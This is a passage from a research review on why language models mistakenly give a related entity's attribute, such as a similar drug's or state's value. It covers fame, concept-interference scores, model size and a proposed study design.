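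| Kind of property | Heit and Rubinstein's participants used different similarities for anatomy and behaviour | Causal in people, unclear in models | Yes |
| Model size | Studies disagree | Causal where researchers trained several sizes on the same data | Yes, if the developer publishes it |

The table can't show which feature matters most, because the studies measured different outcomes. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at answers about invented properties, Kaplan and colleagues at forgotten facts, and Hu and colleagues at choices between two scientists. Feng counted wrong answers that matched a related entity's value, but didn't test most of these features.

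### Knowledge and fame

The best evidence from real entities concerns what the model already knows. In Hu and colleagues' test, a description fits two similar scientists, such as Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, until a final fact rules one out. In this example, the final fact is that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the answer is Witten. The researchers separately asked the models whether each scientist had won the prize. The table compares error rates on the main question for four of the eight model settings.

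| Model | Knew the fact about both scientists | Got at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 2.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning effort | 2.6% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 6.2% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 34.5% | 41.3% |

Knowing both facts helped a lot in the first three models but only a little in DeepSeek. The Gemini figure of 27.3% comes from just 66 questions.

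A model's confidence predicts wrong transfers much less reliably than its answers to separate questions do. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether models picked an obscure option or a popular one, though their accuracy was 45% for the obscure options and 3% for the popular ones.

Hu and colleagues found that models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, whereas the previous result suggests that fame attracts wrong answers. This was true for every model setting, and 61.3% of their questions were of this kind. GPT-5.2's error rate at high effort was 8.2% on these questions and 13.5% on the rest.

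A likely reason is that models have learned more about famous people, including the fact that rules them out. When a model had learned only one of the two facts, it made more errors if the missing fact was the one that rules out the wrong scientist. A question about New Mexico's income limit contains nothing that rules out New York's, so New York's fame would probably cause more errors there than it prevents.

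Researchers can estimate an entity's fame from its Wikipedia popularity, without access to a model's training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often entities occur in OLMo's training text and found a strong correlation with their popularity on Wikipedia.

### Predicting failures from angles

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tried to use a model's internal representations of the concepts in a question to predict whether the model would get it wrong. They assume that a model represents concepts as directions in its activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must lie close together. If a question needs two concepts with similar directions, the two may interfere with each other, and the model may fail to combine them.

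For a question that involves *n* concept directions **a**₁ to **a**ₙ, the interference score is

score = the largest value, over all *i*, of (1/*n*) × Σ |cos(**a**ᵢ, **a**ⱼ)|, summed over every *j* other than *i*.

In words, add up how much each concept overlaps with the others, take the largest total and divide it by the number of concepts. Suppose the command "jump left twice" involves three concepts with these made-up cosine similarities:

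- jump and left: 0.6
- jump and twice: 0.2
- left and twice: 0.1

The totals are 0.8 for "jump", 0.7 for "left" and 0.3 for "twice", so the score is 0.8/3, or about 0.27. With two concepts, the score is half their cosine similarity, so "jump left" would score 0.30.

Before computing the angles, the researchers subtract the average activation for a group of prompts from each activation in the group. Suppose two activations are (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1), and their group's average is (5, 0, 0). Their raw cosine similarity is 25/26, or 0.96, because of the shared 5. After subtraction they are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles. This step turned out to be essential, because without it, higher scores went with more correct answers rather than fewer in one of the tests.

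Lu and colleagues tested the score in three settings:

1. They trained small models from scratch on SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice", and tested them on combinations missing from the training data.
2. They asked language models two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only the questions for which the model could answer both steps separately.
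3. They asked for facts in ten languages other than English. They took the direction of the fact from the English version of the question and a set of directions for the language from ordinary text in it.

In each setting they ranked the questions from highest to lowest score and checked whether the failures came near the top. They measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of failures among the questions ranked at or above each failure, averaged over all failures. If the first and third of four questions are failures, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and their average is about 0.83. A random ranking scores about the overall failure rate, which is 0.5 in this example, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

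| Setting and model | Random ranking | Ranking by interference |
|---|---|---|
| Commands, largest gain | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Commands, smallest gain | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| Two-step questions, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Two-step questions, OLMo (7 billion) | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Two-step questions, Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Dutch, Llama 3.2 (largest gain for a language) | 0.22 | 0.42 |
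| Korean, Llama 3.2 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Chinese, Qwen2.5 (the only loss) | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The score beat a random ranking in 29 of 30 model-language combinations, and the gain was statistically significant in 28. The researchers suggest that Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, may recall some facts directly in Chinese without first representing them in an English-like form.

The score predicts wrong answers, but only modestly. On the two-step questions, it closed between 23% and 41% of the gap between a random ranking and a perfect one. For single questions, its correlation with correctness was only about −0.15 to −0.21. This is strong enough to help choose which questions to test first, but too weak to determine whether to trust a particular answer.

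The score doesn't seem to just repeat simpler information. In the command setting, it correlated with errors more strongly than word frequency or co-occurrence did in 11 of 13 cases. The researchers also trained 75 models on identical data with different random starting points. Each model's own scores tended to predict its errors slightly better than the other models' scores did, so the angles contain some information that the training data alone doesn't supply.

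However, the researchers used graded answers to a tenth of the test questions to choose which layer to read the angles from.

### Angles between siblings

*Adversarial Concept Search* tests whether a model can combine concepts that are all in the question. In a wrong transfer, the wrong attribute comes from an entity that the question doesn't mention. For a question about New Mexico's income limit, the paper's score compares New Mexico with income limits and leaves out New York.

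The score predicted errors less well for two-word commands. Many of the failures were cases such as jumping three times for "jump twice". "Twice" and "thrice" are siblings in this small language, so the model was making something like a wrong transfer. The angle between "jump" and "twice" contains no information about "thrice".

Applying the formula to the two siblings instead fails when they are the only members of their group, as ordinary and slow-release venlafaxine might be. Subtracting the average of two activations from each leaves exact opposites, with a cosine of −1. The formula ignores the sign, so every such pair gets the maximum score of 0.5, however easily the model can tell the two apart. Larger groups, such as the 50 states, avoid this problem, but a state that differs from the average in the opposite way to New Mexico would still score as high as one that differs in the same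 way. A measure for siblings should probably keep the sign.

The angle between two entities' representations may not predict wrong transfer well. Sakata and colleagues found only a weak link between how well a model separates the representations and how often it tells the entities apart.

The original score might still be useful for names made of two parts. "Venlafaxine XL" combines a drug with a type of release, and a model that fails to combine them may answer for the drug alone, which usually means the ordinary tablets. A high score for that pair would be a reason to test the product early. The scores would also take little compute, because a shop with 1,000 products and 20 attributes has 20,000 possible questions but only 1,020 concepts to measure. Nobody seems to have tried this on product names, and because a high score would only predict some kind of error, the shop would still have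 to check whether the wrong answers match the related product's value.

### Do larger models make more wrong transfers?

Three findings about model size seem to conflict. Sobotka and colleagues found that larger models spread a new property to a sibling entity less than smaller models did when all were given the same data. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models more often replaced a rarer fact with a popular one. Mo and colleagues found that larger models relied more on the endings of invented drug names in multiple-choice questions.

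One possible explanation, though the drug names don't fit it, is that the sibling in Sobotka and colleagues' experiment had no stored value to displace. Larger models might be less likely to fill in a missing value but more likely to replace a rare fact with a related entity's. However, the models had no facts about dimicillin either, and the larger ones filled in the missing value more often.

The amount of training data explains the drug-name results better than model size does. Mo and colleagues compared finished models, and the larger ones had probably been trained on far more text, including more drug names. Sobotka and colleagues found that models with more prior training spread new properties more strongly, so the extra training could outweigh the effect of size. It could also explain Zhang and colleagues' result, but only if their larger models were already pretrained, which is unclear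 from their paper.

Timing probably doesn't explain why Sobotka and colleagues found less spread in larger models, because they found this during the first 1,000 steps as well as the last 1,000. Timing was another candidate because larger models started and stopped overshadowing sooner in Huang, Yan and colleagues' experiments.

The conflict may also come partly from how Sobotka and colleagues measure spread. Their induction advantage compares the sibling's property with those of more distant relatives. Suppose a small model gives an entity its sibling's property with a probability of 0.20 and a distant relative's with 0.05, and a large model gives 0.30 and 0.15. The advantage falls from about 1.4 to 0.7, although the large model makes both transfers more often. Sobotka and colleagues compare the advantage across sizes, but not the two probabilities behind it. They could test this explanation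 by comparing those probabilities in the models they already have.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect larger models to do better on rare facts. It analyses a simple network that learns several tasks but has room for a limited number of features. The network keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency times the feature's strength. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and each task has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. The rare task's strongest feature then ranks fifth in utility, so a network with room for only four features keeps none of the rare task's features.

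| | 1st feature | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common task | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Rare task | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

A network with room for four features uses all four for the common task, while one with room for five also learns the strongest feature of the rare task. More training doesn't help the smaller network, because whatever it learns from a rare example fades while it trains on common ones. OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters showed the same pattern when trained on ordinary text with new tasks mixed in. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

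But the tasks in the simple network share no features, whereas siblings share most of theirs, which is why models confuse them. The theory is therefore good evidence that a larger model is more likely to store the slow-release tablet's schedule, but weaker evidence that it will keep that schedule separate from the ordinary tablet's.

The data explanation seems most likely for the drug names, while the conflict between spread and overshadowing is unresolved. An experiment could settle much of this by training models of several sizes on several amounts of data, with half of the siblings having a stored value of their own and half not. Sobotka and colleagues suggest varying size and data together as future work. Until someone does, a model's size is a poor basis for predicting wrong transfers.

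### A study that could separate the features

In real data the features come together. Two drugs in the same class usually have similar names, similar descriptions and similar representations, and one of them is often much better known. A study has to find pairs that break these links. Drug names offer some:

| | Same class | Different class |
|---|---|---|
| **Same ending** | Omeprazole and pantoprazole (both reduce stomach acid) | Omeprazole and aripiprazole (an antipsychotic) |
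| **Different ending** | Diazepam and chlordiazepoxide (both benzodiazepines, which reduce anxiety) | Diazepam and pantoprazole |

If similar spelling predicts wrong transfers, omeprazole's attributes should turn up in answers about aripiprazole, whereas if a shared drug category predicts them, diazepam's should turn up in answers about chlordiazepoxide.

To separate popularity from similarity, the researchers would need some pairs in which both drugs get about the same number of Wikipedia views and others in which one gets ten times as many. The pairs would fall into eight groups, depending on whether the two drugs are about equally popular, whether their names share an ending, and whether they belong to the same class.

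Written descriptions can supply a finer measure of similarity. Hu and colleagues removed the names from 9,090 scientists' profiles, turned each profile into a vector, and scored each pair by

cosine similarity × *m* / (*m* + 7),

where *m* is the number of recorded attributes in the shorter profile. The second factor guards against pairs that look alike only because little is known about them. Two profiles with a cosine of 0.9 score 0.27 if the shorter one has three attributes and about 0.68 if it has 21. Hu and colleagues kept only the top 0.01% of pairs, so they can't show how errors change with similarity. A new study should include moderately similar pairs too.

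Each pair needs questions about shared attributes, to measure how much the model gains from treating the drugs alike, and questions about distinguishing attributes, to measure how much it loses. The researchers should also record how often each attribute differs between siblings in general. A model that takes the kind of attribute into account should make fewer wrong transfers on attributes that usually differ, such as dose, than on those that rarely do.

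The researchers can count the wrong answers that match the sibling's value, then subtract the number that match the value of an equally popular drug from another class. If a model gives 60 wrong answers, of which 27 match the sibling's value and 6 match the unrelated drug's, the excess is 21, or 35% of the errors. Asking each question in several wordings would also show whether the model had the right value but failed to use it.

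The study would need about 200 wrong answers in each group to tell a match rate of 20% from one of 10%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Eight groups would need about 1,600. A model that gets 30% of the questions wrong would have to answer more than 5,000 questions, and one that gets 5% wrong more than 30,000. There may not be enough suitable pairs of drugs, so the researchers would probably have to add state laws and product versions.

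Researchers could use the results to fit a model that estimates the probability of a wrong transfer from all the features together, then test it on a different subject. If a model fitted to drugs also ranked the errors on state laws better than chance, the features would be useful for prediction in general. The precision-recall measure that Lu and colleagues used would work here too.

This would not show which features *cause* the errors, because nobody can assign popularity to real drugs at random. In a second experiment, researchers could fine-tune an open model on invented drugs, setting the popularity ratio, the names and the number of shared attributes independently.

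Several studies use parts of this design. Feng asked about real laws and compared wrong answers with other states' values, but did not match the states on popularity or similarity. Hu and colleagues used pairs of very similar scientists and recorded how famous each one was. But their models had to choose between two names, so nearly every wrong answer was the other scientist's name, and no baseline could separate confusion from guessing. Mo and colleagues separated the ending of a drug's name from the rest, but traced errors to particular related drugs in only a handful of cases. None of the studies of drugs, products or laws discussed above matches siblings on popularity and counts how many wrong answers are the sibling's value.
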